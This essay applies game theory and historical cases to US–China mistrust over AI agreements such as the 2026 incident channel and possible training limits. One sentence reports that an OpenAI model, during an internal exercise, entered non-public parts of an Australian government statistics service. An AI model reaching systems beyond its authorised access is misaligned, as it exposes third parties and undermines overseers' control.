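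But Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls. In 2025, it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then reversed that decision within months. It later approved the more powerful H200. A government determined to hold China back regardless of the consequences would have allowed neither chip. Cai sees the second Trump administration as more "transactional" than its predecessor, and its officials as freer to make deals.

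Cai reports that American chip companies want to keep selling in China because a ban would speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. If Trump's officials accept this argument, a suspicious reader in Beijing could see the sales as another way of keeping China dependent. Washington has also tightened its policy again, moving in November 2026 to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

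Beijing is therefore right that America tries to slow China's AI, but it would be wrong to see this as a steady campaign. The export controls are also poor evidence of whether Washington would break a pledge, since refusing to sell a chip breaks no AI agreement. They matter more because they could reduce what China gains from a future agreement. If Washington kept tightening them after both sides had agreed to limit training, China would be more tempted to leave.

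### Are the safety talks a trick?

Some Americans do value safety talks for what they reveal about China, which would alarm an analyst at Yuyuan Tantian. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

The former officials may have chosen that argument because it works on people in Washington who distrust any contact with China. A government that learns what its rival fears also learns something about that rival's weaknesses. Thorbecke, who favours the talks, wants each side to see enough of the other's worries that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for racing. The same exchange of information could be used to find weaknesses or to reduce suspicion.

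The timing suggests that Washington was motivated partly by fear. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at cyberattacks, "spooked" American officials into opening a dialogue. If so, they opened it because their estimate of r or C had risen, and that higher estimate would also make it easier for them to keep a pledge.

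### Trump's conditions

In mid-September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" raising things that "won't happen". He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (ChinaTechNews, 2026)). These remarks imply a high W and a low r, which is how an exploiter would see AI.

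On the day of the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." He expected no moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His claim about China's position fits poorly with Xi's public calls for cooperation on AI safety. Either Trump knew something from private conversations, or he had misjudged what Beijing wanted.

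By November Trump's tone had softened. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, so long as regulations did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November, at the APEC meeting, he opposed global regulation of AI. The next day he said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). China's account of their meeting gives little more detail.

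A government has assurance-game preferences if it will accept limits if and only if its rival does. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, considers this the only rational kind of restraint. Trump's remark to CBS comes close to it, but his condition was that America should not fall far behind. That condition would be met if both sides kept a pledge, but also if China kept it and America broke it. An exploiter could set the same condition, because exploiters also dislike being the only one to hold back. Trump would differ from an exploiter if he were willing to keep the limits when he was sure that China was keeping them, and he has not said whether he would.

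Trump's dislike of regulation at home is evidence that he isn't a security seeker, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. If China isn't bound by anything, a security seeker may also refuse to restrain its own companies, because it would get −l by holding back alone. The rejection of global rules is stronger evidence, because those rules would bind China too. But that could also be because Trump dislikes international bodies and would rather deal with Xi directly.

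He also seems to have been wrong when he told CBS that China had no such restrictions. Arcesati describes Chinese generative AI companies struggling with "cumbersome regulatory obligations" as early as 2024. Many of these obligations concern political content, so they may do little to prevent a catastrophe. But a president who thinks Chinese developers are unregulated will overestimate how far a domestic safety law would set America back in the race.

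### Does a divided government have a payoff?

The president is only part of the American government. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, though neither it nor the other proposals are law.

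Cai describes disagreement among Americans: Republicans fear that early regulation would let China win, Democrats worry about jobs and discrimination, and companies take positions that suit their business models. But she concludes that they disagree only about how to compete. That conclusion leaves out an important group. A month after the interview appeared, the head of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, with public support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Sanders was proposing the ban.

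When factions disagree enough, a country may have no consistent preferences for a rival to judge. Suppose three equally powerful groups in Washington rank the outcomes as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Those who fear a catastrophe** | Kept pledge | One-sided lead | Open race |
| **Those who want to dominate** | One-sided lead | Open race | Kept pledge |
| **Those who oppose treaties but hate to break one** | Open race | Kept pledge | One-sided lead |

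Two of the three groups prefer a kept pledge to a one-sided lead, so the country looks like a security seeker. Two also prefer a one-sided lead to an open race, but two prefer an open race to a kept pledge, so the ranking is circular. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means that no value of g describes the country, whose choice depends on which two options come to a vote.

In practice, the American constitution gives some people much more influence than others over foreign commitments. Beijing can reasonably concentrate on the president's payoffs while that president is in office, but it then has to consider the next president's.

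Suppose Beijing has a g of 0.5 and an l of 2, which gives a mistrust threshold of 20 per cent. It sees a 10 per cent chance that the current administration is an exploiter and a separate 15 per cent chance that its successor will be. It would accept a pledge that covered only the current administration. The chance that both would keep a longer pledge is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent, so the chance that at least one would break it is about 23 per cent. If a breach by either would leave Beijing fully exposed, it should refuse the longer pledge, even though it thinks each administration would probably comply.

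This would be prudent, and Beijing has evidence for it. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after the Obama administration negotiated it, and he rescinded some of Biden's orders on AI. But Trump's understanding with Xi on military operations rests on much the same principle as the one Biden reached with him on nuclear weapons. Beijing would be misjudging America if it assumed the next president was certain to act in bad faith, or took its doubts about that president as proof that the present one was lying.

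Washington has a similar problem with Beijing. Xi has been in power since 2012, and his successor might see AI differently. China has no election campaign in which Americans could hear the successor's views in advance.

### Two pictures that only partly match

An Associated Press report, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), notes that each country sees the other as the problem. Each also tends to describe its own ambitions as generous. CISS's *Beyond the AI race* says China treats AI as a public good to share with developing countries, while the House chairmen saw China's free models as an attempt to make other countries dependent. Washington says it is offering its allies the best technology, but Cai sees a contest for dominance over the global AI market.

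Both sides also have people who treat the other's talk of safety as a tactic, such as those at the American Edge Project and Yuyuan Tantian. Some writers in each country have also believed that the other was ahead. The Chinese military authors worried about America's lead during years when American news outlets ran headlines saying that China was winning.

But the two countries accuse each other of different things. Americans who distrust China usually predict that it would sign a pledge and secretly break it. Chinese writers seldom predict this of the United States. They expect Washington to propose unequal terms, restrict Chinese technology whatever it signs, or use safety as a reason to exclude Chinese companies. In payoff terms, the Americans are complaining that China's g is too high, while the Chinese are complaining that a kept pledge would be worth too little to China.

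Steps that reassure one side may worry the other. Americans want inspectors in Chinese data centres because they fear hidden training runs. A Chinese official who already suspects that safety talks are a way of finding China's weaknesses would see a demand for inspectors as confirmation.

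## What does each kind of mistake do to an AI commitment?

Fear that the other side will cheat can damage an AI commitment at any stage, from before anyone proposes it until one side withdraws. US–China talks on AI have involved plenty of suspicion, but the two governments have promised each other so little that it is hard to show what harm it has done.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The two sides seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier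 climate talks. That November, Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons, but announced no way to verify it.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The two sides held a first exchange during trade talks just before the September summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchange candid and constructive. At the summit, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents.

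The two governments then described this agreement in slightly different words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't mention an agreement on the term and uses "AI" throughout.

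Trump likes the term, and Chinese diplomats may have seen no reason to argue about it or to use it at home. That explanation is more likely than bad faith on either side, but a suspicious American could conclude that Beijing had broken its first promise within a day, and a suspicious Chinese official that Washington had made the promise up.

The lack of detail about the channel matters more. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said each side could alert the other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list testing. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI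 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added little detail. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described the understanding on military AI. The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

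It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. In an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri still described it as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Even if the exchange was delayed, mistrust would be only one possible reason.

### One suspicion, two pledges

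The same level of suspicion can ruin one pledge but not another. Let the temptation, g, be 0.5 for both the incident channel and a limit on training runs, which neither government has promised. If one state reports its accidents while its rival hides its own, the reporting state suffers some embarrassment and gives away some information, so let its exposure, l, be 0.5. If one state stops training while its rival continues, the state that stopped could fall far behind, so let l be 2. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

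The mistrust threshold derived earlier, (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), is 50 per cent for the channel and 20 per cent for the training limit. It applies to a state choosing between keeping a pledge and breaking it while a peaceful rival keeps it. But a state that openly refuses to join cannot expect its rival to hold back, so its payoff is 0. Joining in good faith is better than refusing as long as the risk of facing an exploiter is below 1/(1 + l).

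| | Incident channel (l = 0.5) | Training limit (l = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping the pledge beats secretly breaking it** | Up to a 50% risk | Up to a 20% risk |
| **Joining in good faith beats openly refusing** | Up to a 67% risk | Up to a 33% risk |

Suppose a government sees a 35 per cent chance that its rival is an exploiter. Keeping its word on the channel is worth about 0.48 and breaking it about 0.33, so it will join and report honestly. Keeping a training limit is worth −0.05, so it will refuse the limit. If the evidence supported only a 10 per cent chance, its exaggerated suspicion would not harm the channel but would make it turn down a training limit worth 0.7.

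At a risk of 25 per cent, a security seeker's payoff is 0 if it refuses the training limit, 0.25 if it signs and keeps it, and about 0.38 if it signs and secretly trains anyway. So a state that would gladly keep the limit with a partner it trusted might sign in bad faith out of fear. If the rival found out, it would probably conclude that the state was an exploiter.

The agreement of September 2026 fits this pattern. Both governments were suspicious, and they agreed to a dialogue and a channel that carry little risk for either. But two exploiters might also have accepted such low-risk commitments, so the agreement is weak evidence of how either government would treat a training limit.

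### Before anyone signs

A government that is sure its rival would break a training limit has no reason to propose one, and there is little evidence of offers that were never made. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the new dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Mistrust may be part of the reason, but both governments had other reasons. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", an objection that would apply even if China were certain to comply. Chinese leaders had also criticised the idea of deliberately restricting AI development.

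Delay is equally hard to interpret. In May 2026 Bessent said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China was still working out which ministries to send, but an American who already distrusted Beijing might have suspected stalling.

When one side makes an offer, the other may take it for a trap. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, according to Asia Times (2026). That autumn, both countries saw the same warnings about AI as a trick by the other side. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others called for stricter regulation of advanced AI, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help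 China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help America.

It is reasonable to suspect an offer of restraint, because a country that intends to exploit its rival has the most to gain if the rival holds back, and would readily make such an offer. The Chinese commentators were also partly right, since the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. That doesn't show that the talks were a trap. The suspicion did not stop Beijing from agreeing to the talks, but it might well have stopped Beijing from agreeing to a training limit.

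The terms of an agreement can cause trouble even when both sides want one. Inspections reduce the danger of being cheated but may give away secrets. Suppose Beijing would join a training limit at any risk of American cheating up to 33 per cent, as in the table. If inspectors could catch cheating early, and so cut Beijing's loss from being cheated from 2 to 0.5, that figure would rise to 67 per cent. But if Beijing also expected inspectors in its own data centres to learn secrets worth 0.6 to it, whatever Washington does, the figure would fall to about 27 per cent, which is lower than with no inspections.

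If the inspectors would really learn secrets worth only 0.1, the correct figure would be 60 per cent. At a 40 per cent risk, Beijing would be rejecting terms it ought to accept, because it had mistaken a safeguard for espionage. Washington would see only the refusal, which it would also see from a government that planned to cheat.

No public evidence shows that the two governments have reached this point over AI, because they have not agreed to any inspections. But both have reasons to worry about sharing technical information. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. If he was right, American caution about joint work on model testing would not be a misjudgment. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with nonsensitive technical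 information, which would limit the risk to both countries.

### After both sides have signed

A state that signs a pledge usually also hedges, meaning it protects itself in case the other side cheats. Security seekers and exploiters both hedge, so a government that already expects cheating may take ordinary hedging as proof of cheating.

Both governments hedged in November 2026. In the days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips and signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about the agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, China News Service reported. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply. None of this broke a known AI commitment, and neither government publicly treated it as a breach.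 The leaders met as planned and spoke warmly.

An accident could be harder to handle. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

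A channel with vague rules might even make this worse. For example, Beijing might expect 80 of every 100 such intrusions to be accidents and 20 to be attacks. It might also think Washington would report 90 per cent of the accidents and pass off 60 per cent of the attacks as accidents. Beijing should then expect 84 reports of accidents, 12 of which would really be attacks. A report would therefore lower its estimate of the chance that an intrusion was an attack from 20 to about 14 per cent. If Washington stayed silent, that estimate would rise to 50 per cent.

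Suppose the rules are so unclear that Washington would report only half of the accidents. Beijing would expect reports of 40 accidents and 12 attacks. An honest warning would now raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 23 per cent, because an attacker looking for an excuse would be more likely to use the channel than an innocent government that was unsure whether it had to report.

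At least some people close to the Chinese government appear to see the problem. After the summit, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides needed to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what should follow if one of them failed to report. It also wanted a common definition of a major risk. American and Chinese experts had already discussed risk levels and the meaning of "loss of control" in unofficial talks in Dubai in November 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). Progress between the governments may therefore be slow partly because the task is difficult and time was short. Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian they had left the details for November because the September schedule was so tight.

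Finally, a state may leave a commitment because it expects the other side to leave first. Both sides could want a training limit to last and still rush to leave it, because each may fear that the other expects it to leave and will therefore leave first.

A change of leaders could trigger this. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If the trust is between the two men rather than their governments, both governments know roughly when Trump's departure will end it, and each has a reason to prepare before then. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis asked whether a reputation attaches to a leader, a regime or a country, and concluded that scholars had neither a good theory nor solid evidence.

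No public evidence shows that either country has left an AI commitment for this reason. It may be too early to expect any, since a state that stays in the current channel too long has little to lose.

### Trusting an exploiter

If the rival really is an exploiter, suspicion protects a state from the harm that trust would cause. An exploiter could sign a training limit, wait for the other side to stop, and continue in secret. It could also join the incident channel, collect the other side's warnings and send none of its own.

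Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two accounts of how conflicts get worse. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each takes the other's defensive measures as a threat and responds with more of its own. Reassurance and restraint are the remedy. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and takes concessions as weakness, so it demands more unless the other stands firm and makes credible threats.

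The usual example of a spiral is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany built a battle fleet, Britain built more ships and moved closer to France and Russia, and Germany then felt surrounded. Historians still disagree about how much German ambition was also to blame. The usual example used to argue for deterrence is Hitler. In September 1938, Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, hoping to satisfy him, but he occupied Prague six months later.

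Threatening a frightened state confirms its fears, while making concessions to an expansionist one encourages it. Washington and Beijing could each make either mistake about the other. American policy in November 2026 had elements of both approaches, as Trump discussed guardrails with Xi in the same week that his officials tightened the chip restrictions. A frightened China might think the restrictions mattered more than the talk, and an ambitious one might conclude that America was worried enough to make concessions.

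Firmness also depends on judging the rival's payoffs correctly. According to Jervis, Hitler expected Britain and France to declare war over Poland in 1939 but thought they would make peace once Poland had fallen. Britain and France needed to convince him that they would keep fighting, but they hardly tried because they thought this was obvious. In the 1960s, American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable. The threats failed because the officials had underestimated how much the North valued reunification, for which it was willing to fight the war they were threatening.

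A threat to stop selling chips to China if it broke an AI pledge could fail in the same way. The threat would give Beijing a strong reason to comply only if Beijing badly wanted the chips, and Chinese companies have been ordering few of the best ones they can legally buy. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say more restrictions would only speed up China's efforts to supply itself. They have an obvious motive for saying so, but a US government relying on this threat would need to know whether they were right.

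### Which mistake costs more?

When two security seekers refuse a pledge that both would have kept, each forfeits 1. When a security seeker trusts an exploiter, it loses l. For the incident channel, with an l of 0.5, needless refusal therefore costs twice as much as misplaced trust. For the training limit, with an l of 2, misplaced trust costs twice as much. (The comparison works only within a single pledge, because the 1 at stake in a training limit is probably worth far more than the 1 at stake in a hotline.)

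A sceptic can therefore be right to refuse even when the rival is probably honest. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival is an exploiter, joining the training limit has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, while refusing is worth 0. Refusing is the better decision on that evidence, even though six times out of ten it gives up a good agreement that the rival would have kept.

The same sceptic would be wrong to reject the incident channel, which is worth joining at any risk up to 67 per cent. Anyone who says that Beijing or Washington can't be trusted with any AI agreement must believe either that the rival is almost certainly an exploiter or that even a hotline would leave their own country dangerously exposed.

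Refusing openly also does less damage than signing and cheating out of fear. If both states stay out of the training limit, their combined payoff is 2 lower than if both had kept it. If one signs and secretly breaks it while the other complies, the cheat gets 0.5 and the victim gets −2, so their combined payoff is 3.5 lower. A government that doesn't trust its rival enough to comply should say so, although it may be tempted not to.

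In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) proposes judging the September summit by whether the two sides carry out their commitments rather than by how many new agreements they announce. This is a sensible test for a sceptic, but it can't yet give a clear result for the incident channel. Until the two governments define an incident, either can stay silent about an accident and still claim to have kept its word.

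A sceptic may also argue for waiting, because a government that refuses an agreement can sign it later but may never recover from losing the race. That is a good reason to wait if the race is slow and fairly safe. But the chance to sign may also disappear if racing could itself cause a catastrophe, or if a limit must be in place before someone trains a particular system. A government that refuses today therefore has to judge how much time is left as well as how far it trusts its rival.

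## Can a state find out that it has misjudged its rival?

A government that waits for better evidence about its rival will learn little from what the rival says. Suppose Washington sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is an exploiter, and Beijing then promises never to break an AI pledge. An exploiter would make that promise as readily as a security seeker, so Washington should still put the chance at 30 per cent. Talk is more informative when some states would rather sound hostile, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, but a government can't count on that.

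Actions can reveal more if they hurt an exploiter more than a security seeker. A costly signal is an act that a security seeker is willing to take and an exploiter is not. The difference between the two types matters more than the size of the sacrifice, because if an act is ruinous for both or easy for both, they will make the same choice.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out when such signals can build trust. In his model, each of two states knows whether it is a security seeker or an exploiter, but can only estimate which the other is. In the first round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate on one issue, such as sharing accident reports. Each sees what the other did, and then they choose again on a second issue, such as a limit on training runs. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by a number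 that represents how important the first round is.

In Yoder and Haynes's illustrative payoffs, a security seeker gets 2 if both states cooperate and 1 if it cheats a cooperative rival. For an exploiter, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets −1 if its rival cheats it and 0 if both defect. On the scale used so far, the security seeker has a g and an l of 0.5, which gives it a mistrust threshold of 50 per cent.

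Suppose each state thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other is an exploiter. That is above the threshold, so in a single round even two security seekers would defect. With two rounds, a security seeker might cooperate in the first to find out which type its rival is. If the rival cooperates too, they can go on to the bigger issue. If the rival defects, the security seeker takes a loss and defects in the second round.

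This works only if an exploiter would not make the same gesture. The table shows each type's expected payoff over both rounds if its rival takes cooperation as proof that it is a security seeker and defection as proof that it is an exploiter.

| Importance of the first step (second issue = 1) | Security seeker cooperates / defects | Exploiter cooperates / defects |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.13 |
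| **1** | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| **3** | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 |

When the first step is small, an exploiter does better by pretending to be a security seeker. It gives up very little and gains a one-in-three chance of cheating a trusting rival on the issue that matters, so cooperation doesn't show which type a state is. When the first step is very large, a security seeker is too afraid to take it. In between, a security seeker cooperates and an exploiter doesn't, so each state's choice reveals its type.

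If t, the probability that the rival is a security seeker, is below one half, these payoffs separate the two types when the importance of the first step is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range is 0.67 to 2 when t is one third, and 0.20 to 0.25 when t is one tenth. Deeper mistrust therefore requires a smaller first step and narrows the range, but never closes it. Kydd concluded that two security seekers can always find a suitable signal, however suspicious they are at first.

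Being cheated hurts both types equally, but only an exploiter gives up something it wants by not cheating, so a security seeker will run a bigger risk for the sake of mutual cooperation. According to Kydd, reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take such risks. A companion article, *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000), shows that small gestures can also build trust in groups of more than two, which would matter for an AI agreement that other countries had to join.

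Offensive realists doubt that states can find a signal of the right size. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". At 10 per cent trust, the gesture in the example would have to be worth between a fifth and a quarter of the main issue. Both governments would also have to agree roughly on its value, and nobody can measure an arms cut or a safety law that precisely.

### Gorbachev's concessions

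Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In February 1987, Moscow stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles had to wait for agreement on strategic weapons and missile defence. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), it later agreed to scrap the SS-23, a missile it had only just deployed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, and by June 1991 they had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

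In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. The forces numbered 5.3 million, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. President Reagan told reporters that history would regard the cut as significant if Moscow carried it out "speedily and in full".

An exploiter that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep those missiles and troops. But an American who distrusted Moscow could still explain the cuts away. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation noted that a shortage of recruits already made such a large army hard to maintain, and that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction units.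 These were sensible points to raise, because they were all relevant to whether an exploiter would have made the same cuts. The incoming Bush administration was reluctant to meet Gorbachev even halfway, according to the National Security Archive (2008).

By then, changes inside the Soviet Union had begun to persuade some Americans. In 1986, Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Between 1986 and 1988, exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 to 80,000. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, later wrote that the Soviet foreign minister's changing attitude to human rights probably did most to convince Secretary of State George Shultz that the two men had compatible goals.

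Domestic policy has an advantage as a signal because its results depend less on what the rival does. Freeing Sakharov would not have left the Soviet Union open to attack even if Washington had been planning one. Suppose a share s of the payoff from a policy depends only on the state's own preferences and the rest depends on the rival. If a security seeker with g = 0.5 and l = 2 is certain that the rival will cheat, the cooperative policy yields s − 2(1 − s) and the alternative yields 0.5s, so the cooperative policy is better whenever s is above 0.8. A government can adopt such a policy however deeply it distrusts its rival, and it doesn't have to get the policy's size exactly right.

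The policy must also be one that exploiters tend to dislike. A speed limit, for example, would reveal nothing about foreign intentions. The policy does not have to be liberal. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, his crackdown on communists helped convince American officials that he was on their side. The link between policy at home and conduct abroad is always loose, so domestic signals may be most useful for creating enough trust for a first agreement.

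### Testing reassurance with real players

In a 1987 experiment, Plous studied what a state should do if it suspects that it is in a perceptual dilemma, in which each side wants mutual restraint but thinks the other wants an advantage. Plous put some players in that position and others in a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment compared a strategy of matching the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching.

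Matching the other player's moves, by itself, sustained competition in both games, along with competitive attitudes and emotions. Opening with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as one would expect if the opening moves corrected a mistake. Cooperating first can correct a player who wrongly expects betrayal, but it only shows a player who wants to cheat that its rival is easy to cheat. A state that merely matches gives a frightened rival no reason to change its mind until that rival risks cooperating first.

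A government could test its rival with a generous opening, since the response is evidence of the rival's type. But the government's payoff is −l each time an exploiter takes advantage, so the test suits issues where l is small.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model directly with 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and gave each player the payoffs of a security seeker or an exploiter. Players knew their own type and the probability (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was a security seeker. The importance of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times that of the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and then played the second round. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

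Signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round had an importance of 0.2, security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so exploiters were often pretending. The security seekers' share rose to nearly 85 per cent when the importance was 2. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most in the second round when the first was of medium importance.

They still cooperated far less than the model predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and importance, every pair of security seekers should have cooperated in the second round. The actual rate peaked at just over 40 per cent across all levels of trust, and at 54 per cent when trust was high. When trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of such pairs failed to cooperate even at medium importance. Contrary to Kydd's claim, initial mistrust made reassurance considerably harder.

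Some of this was pessimism that cost players money. Security seekers defected in the first round 43 per cent of the time when cooperating was the better choice. In one high-trust case, cooperating earned an average of $0.91 and defecting $0.65. Players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation, which raised their trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Dislike of risk could explain the defections but not the poorer guesses.

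Governments might be more careful than students, but they face a harder task. The students knew the true odds, saw exactly what their partners had done, and dealt with partners whose preferences could not change between rounds.

### How two security seekers can stay wrong

A cooperative gesture may do harm if states can misread each other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse this in a repeated game in which two states take turns to move first. A kept pledge sometimes looks broken to the rival, and the state that kept it does not know how the rival read it.

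Suppose Washington and Beijing are both security seekers with a g of 0.5 and an l of 2. Each initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is an exploiter, and a kept pledge has a 10 per cent chance of looking broken. As in the earlier example, the state that moves first will keep the pledge if it puts the risk of an exploiter below about 26 per cent. The two governments can then get stuck as follows:

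1. Washington keeps the pledge, but Beijing thinks it broke it. Out of 1,000 such rivals, all 100 exploiters would break the pledge and 90 of the 900 security seekers would seem to. Beijing's estimate that Washington is an exploiter rises to 100 in 190, or about 53 per cent.
2. It is Beijing's turn to move first, and it races. Washington doesn't know that Beijing misread it. It reasons that a security seeker would appear to race 19 per cent of the time, either because it had misread Washington or because Washington was now misreading it. Its own estimate rises to 100 in 271, or about 37 per cent.
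3. Washington races in the third round. Beijing learns nothing from this, because a security seeker that had seen Beijing race would do the same. Its estimate stays at 53 per cent, and both sides race in every later round.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap. A single misreading can cause it, even when both governments reason well, because Washington cannot tell that Beijing is racing in response to something Beijing thought it saw. If both sides knew about every misreading, Washington would understand why Beijing was racing and would keep cooperating until Beijing read one of its moves correctly. Two security seekers would then always end up cooperating. An incident channel could therefore help by letting each government tell the other what it believes has happened, as well as what it has done.

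The model assumes that each side cares only about the current round, so neither will accept a loss now to correct the other's mistake. A more patient government that suspected it was in this trap could escape it with the kind of gesture Kydd described.

In this example, traps become rarer as information improves, which is what Kydd expected of conflicts between security seekers. Exploiters in the model never cooperate, so one cooperative move, read correctly, proves that a state is a security seeker.

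The result changes if each side remembers only the latest round, as new leaders might if they inherit a quarrel without knowing how it began. After several rounds, a conflict is weak evidence about the other side, because an old misreading could easily have started it, so a security seeker eventually tries cooperation again. With the numbers above, it does so every four rounds. If the chance of a misreading falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, an apparent betrayal looks much more likely to be deliberate, and the security seeker tries again only every 26 rounds. The state that moves first would then race in about 12 per cent of rounds, only slightly less than the 14 per cent when the chance of a misreading is 10 per cent.

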